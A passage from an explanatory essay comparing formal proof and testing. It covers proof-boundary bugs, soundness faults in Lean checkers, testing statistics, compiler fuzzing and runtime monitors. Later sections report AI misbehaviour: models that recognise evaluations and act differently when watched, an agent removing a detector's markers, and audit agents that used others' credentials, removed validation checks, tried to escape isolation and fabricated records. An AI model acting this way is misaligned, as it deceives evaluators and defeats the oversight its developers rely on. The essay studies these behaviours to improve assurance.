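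The theorem about compressing and decompressing also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed. An attacker can send it anything.

### Assumptions about the network and the disk

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even when some servers crash or messages are lost. The protocols that keep them consistent are notoriously hard to implement. The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols, although they had searched for protocol bugs in particular.

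| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server that can't open its saved data assumes there is none, and answers as if it were new |
| Verification tools | 3 | With an incompatible library installed, the verifier passes incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A test meant to detect inconsistent data can never fail |

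In one of the eleven, a valid proof assumed a more reliable network than the one the program used. Chapar's algorithm assumes that each message between servers arrives exactly once, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that sometimes loses or duplicates messages. Suppose Alice writes "no question yet" and then replaces it with a question, which Bob answers. If a second copy of Alice's first message arrives late, it overwrites the question, and a third person sees Bob's answer next to "no question yet". Chapar was supposed to make this impossible, but it does so only on a network that delivers every message exactly once.

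Another bug crashed code that Verdi's tools had generated directly from a proved function. When a server recovered after falling more than 500,000 requests behind, the function used up the memory available for nested calls. The proof showed that the function returns the right list but didn't cover how much memory it needs to build the list.

The connecting code was usually only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs there. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests aimed at the boundary, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Their study left out bugs in the operating system and the hardware, so it doesn't show that those deeper layers are safe. The three systems were also research prototypes, so their bug counts are a poor guide to how many bugs a commercial product would have.

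The researchers changed seven lines of IronFleet so that the server could carry out the same request twice, and the changed program still passed verification. They considered this a bug, but the developers replied that they had never meant to guarantee that each request would be carried out only once, and added a comment to say so.

### Knowing where the proof ends

A 2026 dispute over libcrux, a cryptographic library from Cryspen, also concerned the proof boundary. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reported thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in code without proofs. One, a byte-order mistake, caused real decryption failures in the part of Signal's protocol that protects against quantum computers. In another, a 32-bit message counter could wrap round to zero, making the library reuse numbers that are safe to use only once.

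Bhargavan (2026) replied on behalf of Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that the company always tells its users and customers what it verifies, against which specifications and under what assumptions. But he also wrote that he had learned to resist simplifying these guarantees for a wider audience, and that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation. He said nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code.

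Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, responded with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), which describes three errors in the part that was supposed to have proofs. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, the method for agreeing on keys. One step of ML-KEM scales a number up and rounds it, and should leave 0 unchanged. In the specification, it turned 0 into 832 at one setting, apparently because someone had copied a rounding constant from the formula above. The third error was a lemma stating that certain values fit into a single bit, when they can be as large as 4,095.

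A proof checker should have caught all three. The program does the rounding correctly, so a proof that it matches the faulty specification should fail. But according to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's build system by default accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, and no automatic test ever turned on full checking for the slow modules, one of which contained the false lemma. The documentation listed that module as fully verified.

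Bhargavan's statement, taken literally, is consistent with these three examples, because none of them makes libcrux compute anything wrong. But it gives users little assurance if nobody had run the proofs in question. Symbolic Software offers audits of cryptographic code, so it has an interest in finding fault with a rival method, but anyone can compare the formulas with the published standard. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* reports that Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

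Cryspen proves properties of Rust code by using a tool called Hax to translate it into F*, a language for writing proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticises Hax. A proof about the translation applies to the original code only if the translator preserves the program's meaning. The same condition applies to proofs that use Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean.

### Compilers, solvers and hardware

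Lean normally has its kernel work through every calculation in a proof. To save time, an author can instead have Lean run the calculation as compiled code and accept the answer, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. The security company behind Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* found a case where this went wrong while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. For some extreme inputs, the compiled version of a function that cuts up text gave a different answer from the function's logical definition. Two different answers to one question make a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. (Anthropic's genuine Lean proof of that theorem has 13 million.)

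Lean's developers fixed the memory fault behind this about three hours after the report, and the remaining mismatch within five days. The kernel had worked correctly. Lean lists any reliance on compiled code as an extra axiom, so a checker that allows only the three standard axioms would have rejected the short proof.

Dafny and Verus have no small kernel that would catch an error in the solver. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* reports that a misplaced overflow check in cvc5, a widely used solver, could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs. The company found the bug while testing its own verifier and has fixed it.

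Hardware faults can also make a proven program fail. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits in the neighbouring rows flip. This could change the data of another program whose proof is flawless, even though no instruction wrote to that data.

### False proofs that a checker accepted

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, written with the help of AI, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Hardly anyone expects the conjecture to be false, but Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a second checker written separately in another programming language.

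Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in the kernel. According to the notes for the repaired version (Lean, 2026), the kernel didn't fully check a certain complicated kind of definition, so a meaningless expression could get through. Anyone who exploited this could prove any statement. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying that the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it is meant to implement. They proposed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. An ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the fault, because Lean's front end also checks definitions and would have rejected this one. The false proof bypassed the front end and sent the definition straight to the kernel.

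The second checker, nanoda, examined the part that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated fault, and the proof exploited both faults. Jeremy Chen had reported the one in nanoda, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that strong models had simply become able to find such bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's fault because its developers had carried over that part from the official kernel.

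A disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract much more suspicion than a false proof that a program is safe would, because the people who asked for the safety proof would be hoping for that result.

Other checkers have had similar faults. An AI-assisted search had earlier found seven soundness bugs in Rocq (formerly Coq), which checked the proofs about busy beavers and sorting networks. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, acknowledges in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that his proof assistant has had soundness bugs too. These bugs cast little doubt on older theorems, because a proof that doesn't rely on a bug is unaffected, and people making an honest attempt at a proof rarely trigger one by accident.

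A system that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find flaws in the checker. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, commented on the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening" (Openwall, 2026). Within weeks, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove a false statement, all found by the company's internal models. According to Lean's September release notes, all three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone checking a stranger's proof but not their own.

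| Fault, and when Lean released a repair | Who found it | What would still have caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Checking in a separate process |
| Kernel, 28 July (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar, with AI help | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| Kernel, August: remembered answers | OpenAI's models | nanoda |
| Kernel, August: a missing check on types | OpenAI's models | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
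| Runtime, August | OpenAI's models | Any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

None of the remedies in the last column works for every row.

### What the usual remedies leave open

The oldest remedy is to keep the kernel small, so that people can read all of it. But even a small kernel depends on other software. Lean's official kernel uses the runtime to manage memory and the GMP library to calculate with large numbers. According to Lean's 21 August release notes, versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases, and some official Lean releases had included one of these versions.

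Making a kernel faster also makes it more complex. One of the August faults arose because the kernel stored the answers to earlier comparisons, to avoid repeating them, in a way that could change later answers. A kernel without such shortcuts would be easier to trust but probably too slow for the longest proofs.

Another remedy is to check the proof in a separate process. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is reading it, and a malicious program can tamper with a kernel running in the same process. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool, Comparator, for proofs from untrusted people or systems. It has Lean process the file in isolation and export the result as plain data. It then passes the data to a kernel that the file's programs can't reach, and confirms that the theorem is the one the user asked for. This would have protected users from the fault that Hulin found,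 but it didn't stop the Collatz proof, because the false step was in the exported data. The notes for Lean's release of 10 August list five definite soundness bugs, including those two, and Comparator protected its users from three of them.

The third remedy is to run several checkers written by different people. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument, that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another. If two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in 10,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only one in 100 million.

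This calculation is reasonable for honest mistakes, but it can fail when checkers share a fault. lean4lean shared one with the official kernel because of copied code, and nanoda also shared one of the August faults. The calculation can also fail when an AI system searches for a proof that both checkers accept, because the faulty proofs it finds aren't random. If each checker has a different fault, the system can try to exploit the two together, as the Collatz proof did. The developers conclude that a second checker still works if people keep both up to date, since the attack needed two distinct bugs.

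People can also test checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena runs each one on a set of valid proofs and a set of invalid ones. The arena's *sonanoda* page lists an experimental checker that accepted 100 of 102 valid proofs and rejected all 49 invalid ones. The second result is the important one for safety, but such a test set can only contain tricks that someone has already thought of.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

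A more ambitious remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Candle, which Kumar helped to develop, is a version of an older checker, HOL Light. Its developers used a different checker, HOL4, to prove that every theorem Candle accepts follows in its logic. The proof extends to the machine code that runs, so it rules out both a missing check in the kernel and a mistake in how the compiler translates the kernel.

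Users of Candle still have to trust HOL4, the formal description of the processor and the processor itself. Checking one prover with another still adds assurance, because HOL4 had to check only one proof, which came from people who wanted it to be right. Strangers' proofs go to Candle, so a fault in HOL4 could help an attacker only if it happened to let through a mistake in Candle. Engineering can't remove the need to trust the logic itself, because by Gödel's second theorem, a proof that the logic never leads to a contradiction has to assume something that the logic can't prove.

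Candle doesn't help with Lean proofs, because Lean uses a different and more complicated logic. But Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that two newer Lean checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal argument that they can't accept a false proof.

### A proof that nobody can read

Mathematicians used to check a proof by reading it and treat a computer's check as secondary. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and published the proof only in Lean. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a function that encodes the prime numbers equals zero. If it is true, the number of primes below any given size stays close to its expected value.

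The proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no comments. Alpöge admits he hasn't yet mastered large parts of it. He also drafted a version in ordinary prose with Claude, but that version is more than 250,000 pages long. Reading it at fifty pages a day would take almost fourteen years.

Computers checked the proof much more quickly. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese news report, says that nanoda accepted it after about 28 minutes and con-leche after about three. The proof was also accepted by lean4lean, con-ron and Lean's own checker. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, although Maier notes that a few of the slowest runs, including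 part of the official Comparator check, hadn't finished by the morning of 22 November.

The proof could fail to establish the Riemann hypothesis if all these checkers have unnoticed bugs at the same time, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes is the only way it can be wrong. It could also fail if the formal statement doesn't mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and no checker can test that. People could test it in this case because the statement is short and uses definitions that were already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

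The Collatz affair shows that one proof can exploit bugs in two checkers at once. Some of Alpöge's code also skips the checks in Lean's front end, which would have stopped the Collatz proof, so only the kernels check those parts. But a false proof would now have to get past five checkers, two of which come with arguments for their own soundness, so the proof is far more likely to be correct than false.

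The same checkers give less assurance about a program than about a theorem. A reader of Alpöge's proof has to judge only one famous statement and a few definitions, while DeepMind's proof about Signal depends on a long set of specifications and a description of the processor. Unlike a theorem, a program also has to run on a machine and work with other people's code.

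## What does testing show that proof does not, and the reverse?

Testing runs the real program on a real machine, so it can reveal faults in the runtime, the hardware or the specification that a proof assumes to be correct. Tests can also show roughly how often a program fails, but confirming a very low failure rate would take an impossible amount of testing. A proof covers every input, including rare ones that tests would almost certainly miss.

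### How much n successful tests establish

Suppose a program fails on a proportion p of the inputs it receives in use, and someone tests it on n inputs drawn at random from that use. The probability that all n tests succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−pn</sup>. If p is 3/n or more, this is at most e<sup>−3</sup>, or just under 5 per cent. So after n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n. For example, 3,000 successful tests support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand. (The certificates from randomized smoothing rely on a similar calculation, with 6.9 in place of 3 because they ask for 99.9 per cent confidence.)

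For a system that runs continuously, testers can count hours instead of tests. To claim less than one failure in a billion hours, they need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is probably the most commonly quoted limit for civil airliners. That limit officially excludes software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable. It is also less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

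A tester who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. To give it an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, the tester must therefore first see it run for a billion hours without failing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

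They had in mind flight computers so expensive that a tester could rarely afford more than ten. Ordinary software is much cheaper to copy, and a million copies would accumulate three billion hours of running time in 125 days. But someone still has to supply realistic inputs and judge whether each output is correct.

Fixing bugs as tests reveal them makes a program more reliable, but progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, after 40 failures and repairs the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 it was about 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. With a million copies in use, a fault like that would still appear about every two days. A repair can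 also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of successful tests starts again from zero after each repair.

### What the calculation assumes

Tests can show how often a program fails for ordinary users only if they are independent and resemble real use. Fuzzers ran lean-zip over 105 million times without finding a memory error in its own code, but fuzzers deliberately choose strange inputs and often base new ones on the results of earlier runs. The runs are good evidence that such errors are hard to find, but one can't divide 3 by 105 million to get a failure rate for ordinary users.

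The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to make the program fail. The absolute-value function in the first section fails on one input in 4.3 billion, but an attacker who knows the input can make the function fail every time.

Finally, testing assumes that the program behaves the same way during tests as it does in use. A program that deletes all files on 1 January 2030 will pass any number of tests before then. Selecting systems by their test scores can also break this assumption, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by removing the markers that a detector relied on. A language model may also be able to detect a test from its content.

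### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use, and asked questions such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine need. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test was rated as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

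A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, and one that does think about it may not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites findings by the UK AI Security Institute on two successive versions of Claude Opus. When the institute asked after an interaction, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and version 4.6 45.5 per cent. But the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Counting only these unprompted remarks would have suggested that the newer model was less aware of tests.

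Donnelly and colleagues tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. They then checked three families of detection methods against the symbol. None was reliable, even though this model relied on fairly obvious clues to recognise tests.

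Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of reasoning models with public weights. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a large effect in one tentative experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent.

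Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that compared how often six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases and in 5 to 23 per cent of the real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

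A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models that guessed the purpose correctly succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

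A developer therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that its real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the test results. Anthropic reports that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the published assessment gives little information about whether those choices became better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

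More realistic tests help, but some tasks will always look suspicious to a model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks it covers arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test. The result can still be valid if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use.

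A proof doesn't depend on observing the program's behaviour, so it holds even if the program behaves differently when tested. For example, a proof that an interpreter never deletes a file holds whether or not the program it runs detects that it is being tested.

### Compilers with and without proofs

Compilers allow a fairly direct comparison of testing and proof, because CompCert has a proof and most others don't. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

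Comparing compilers' results to find bugs works only if each test program has a single correct result. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, including the overflow that occurs when `abs` receives the lowest integer. Two compilers can give different results for a program with undefined behaviour without either being wrong. Csmith avoids these cases by analysing each program while generating it and by adding checks to the arithmetic.

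The researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255, so the resulting program treated 1 as larger.

CompCert had bugs too, but none in the parts with proofs. Six were in the unproved code that first reads the C program. Two others came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that the real instruction stores in 16 bits. The assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the faulty code. In response to the six bugs, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the compiler. Csmith then tested the version under development in early 2011 for about six years of processor time without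 finding any wrong code. All the other compilers had bugs in their optimisation stage, where CompCert had none.

Csmith's programs exposed bugs that the compilers' own test suites had missed, although adding these programs to the GCC and LLVM suites hardly increased the proportion of compiler code that ran during testing. Developers often use that proportion to judge whether they have tested enough, but a line of code that works on one input can fail on another.

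Later studies found much the same division. Fonseca and colleagues found bugs around the proved protocols of three distributed systems but none in the protocols themselves, and the crash in lean-zip was in a part without a proof. Random tests can also improve verification tools. According to Frama-C's *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011), developers used Csmith to debug the Frama-C analyser, and the analyser found that Csmith had written some programs with no defined meaning.

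### AI-driven fuzzing

Random testing, or fuzzing, used to require an expert to write a harness for each part of a program. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* describes an AI system that wrote the harnesses for zlib, a widely used compression library. The company told the system what class of bug to look for but not how to look for it. The system chose fuzzing because zlib had been reviewed so thoroughly that reading the code seemed a poor use of time.

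It wrote harnesses for a dozen entry points and compiled several variants of zlib to reach code that the standard version leaves out. It also used compiler options that stop the program when a memory error occurs, so that errors wouldn't pass unnoticed. Its most successful harness found bugs in states that arise only when the operating system can't accept data as fast as zlib produces it. Existing fuzzers, which feed random inputs to zlib's functions, hadn't covered those states.

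Trail of Bits estimates that the work would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The company runs the project jointly with OpenAI and had not yet published the bugs, so outsiders could not judge how serious they were. It does describe one crash that the system did not report because a real program would almost never call the library in the way that caused it. Deciding which failures matter is part of the work of testing, and that work grows when an AI system can produce thousands of failures. Attackers can use the same methods, which makes it less safe to leave a rare bug unfixed.

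### Cost, coverage and change

| | Testing | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The inputs someone tries, on the real program and machine | Every input that the specification allows, in a formal model of the program |
| What it assumes | For a failure rate, that tests resemble use, nobody attacks, and the program behaves the same when tested | That the model, the specification and the checker are right |
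| Cost | Low at first, but ten times as much for a failure rate ten times lower | High at first, but no higher for a billion inputs than for ten |
| Errors it finds | Any failure that a test triggers and someone recognises, including faults in the runtime, hardware or specification | Any violation of the specification in the model, however rare |
| When the program changes | Developers can rerun the tests, but must collect new evidence for a failure rate | Developers must run the checker again and repair any parts of the proof that fail |

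Tests can reveal a wrong specification because a person looking at the output may notice a mistake that nobody thought to rule out, such as a sorting routine that returns an empty list. Proofs can also be wrong, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that finding an error in one doesn't show how often the program fails, which could be constantly or never.

A proof can also stop working when the program hasn't changed. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes memory-copying code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. A newer version of the prover used different methods and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem expected the repair to take him several days, but an AI agent did it in about an hour. He works for AdaCore, which makes the tools, but the changes are public. If AI makes such repairs routine, proofs will become practical for software that changes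 often.

### Tests before the proof, and proofs sent with the code

Testing a claim before trying to prove it can save a lot of work. In property-based testing, a programmer writes a general property, such as "sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once", and a tool checks it on hundreds of generated inputs. If the property is false, the tool often finds a counterexample in seconds, whereas a prover might run out of time, as Blanchard's did on `abs`. If the tool finds no counterexample, the same property can become the specification for a proof.

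Tests are also useful after a proof. Ochem points out that in SPARK, the language his memory code is written in, the statements used in a proof can also run as checks during testing. If one fails on a real machine, something the proof relies on must be wrong.

Proof-carrying code comes with a proof that it obeys a safety rule set by the recipient. A small program on the recipient's machine works out from the code what the proof must establish. If someone tampers with the code on the way, either the proof check fails or the altered code still obeys the rule. The recipient doesn't need to trust the supplier, but would still have to test whether the program does anything useful.

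### Checking each output

Checking each answer is sometimes easier than proving that the program always gives the right one. A program that looks for the factors of a large number may be too complicated to verify, but anyone can multiply the factors it returns. The SAT solver certificates described in an earlier section and AI-written Lean proofs work the same way. Each check covers only one answer, so it has to run every time, and the user needs a plan for when it fails.

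Some checks use random choices without needing the assumptions of ordinary testing. Suppose an untrusted program outputs C as the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A and B the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million multiplications. The two results always agree if C is right, and they differ with a probability of at least one half if C is wrong.

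If C is wrong, the difference between AB and C has a nonzero entry in some row. Changing the matching entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the product of that row and r, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. The probability that thirty independent checks all miss an error is therefore at most 1/2<sup>30</sup>, or about one in a billion, and together they take less than a tenth of the work of multiplying the tables.

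This guarantee holds even if an attacker chose C, provided the attacker couldn't predict r. It also holds if the untrusted program can detect that it is being tested, because a wrong answer is equally likely to fail regardless of why the program produced it. But the guarantee requires an exact definition of a correct answer, which most requests to a language model don't have.

### Monitors with a proved fallback

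A physical system must sometimes act before an answer can be checked, but a small program can monitor a complicated one and take over in time. Suppose a neural network drives the car from earlier sections, which is travelling at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A monitor checks the distance to a stationary obstacle ten times a second. If the distance is too short, the monitor switches to a simple program that only brakes.

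The monitor has to allow for the worst that the network can do before the next check. If the car can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, then in a tenth of a second it can travel 2.0 metres and speed up from 20 to 20.3 metres per second. It would then need another 41.2 metres to stop, so the monitor must take over unless the obstacle is more than 43.2 metres away. This limit changes with the car's speed. A short proof by induction shows that the car still has room to brake after every check, so it never hits the obstacle.

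The proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. It does assume that the sensor and the brakes work and that the road is dry, and these assumptions have to be tested. The design also needs a fallback that is always available, and an aircraft in flight can't stop the way a car usually can.

Combining a tested program with a proved one can also justify claiming a much lower failure rate than testing alone. Suppose 30,000 successful tests show that the network puts the car in danger in at most one in 10,000 situations. Suppose also that engineers judge the chance of any fault in the monitor or its fallback to be at most one in 1,000. An accident requires both a dangerous situation and a fault in the monitor or fallback, so its probability is at most one in ten million. Showing this by testing the whole car would take 30 million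 successful tests.

Multiplying is justified here because whether the monitor contains a fault doesn't depend on which situation the car meets. It isn't justified for the failure rates of two ordinary programs. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Yang and colleagues saw no sign of this among unrelated compilers, so it may depend on the kind of program. The figure of one in 1,000 is only a judgement, and it would be too optimistic if the same misunderstanding affected both the tests and the monitor.

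### Safety cases

A safety case combines such evidence in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the car, a proof might support the claim that the monitor brakes in time, track tests might support the claim about the brakes, and an expert review might support the choice of obstacles. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers state exactly what they claim, because no system can be dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

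Few of these claims are certain, so *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that a safety case should treat confidence formally. Small doubts can matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer is 99 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in a million uses, but has no idea how it behaves otherwise. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent of doubt covers a system that fails every time, so the probability of failure on the next use could be as high as about 1 per cent. Another thousand tests might reduce that figure more than a stricter proof would, because they could rule out the worst case.

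### What frontier developers rely on

The companies that build the most capable models rely mainly on testing and monitoring. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the main evidence for safety cases across the industry, citing documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. In December 2026 OpenAI set out how it measures whether its models behave as intended. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* lists fixed sets of tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that search for bad behaviour, but no formal proofs about the models. Google DeepMind's proof about Signal concerns ordinary software, not the model that wrote it.

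Each of OpenAI's methods makes up for a weakness in another. Fixed tests let the company compare one model with the next, but they cover only known risks and are easier for a model to recognise as tests. Observing real work avoids artificial tests but may miss rare behaviour. The searching agents can find rare behaviour, but their results don't show how often it would occur in normal use.

According to Infobae, those agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked them, tried to leave an isolated environment and made up records. A proof about the surrounding software could establish that a model can't access certain credentials or change certain checks. But nobody has a formal specification that distinguishes made-up records from honest ones in general, so developers still depend on tests and human review to detect fabrication.
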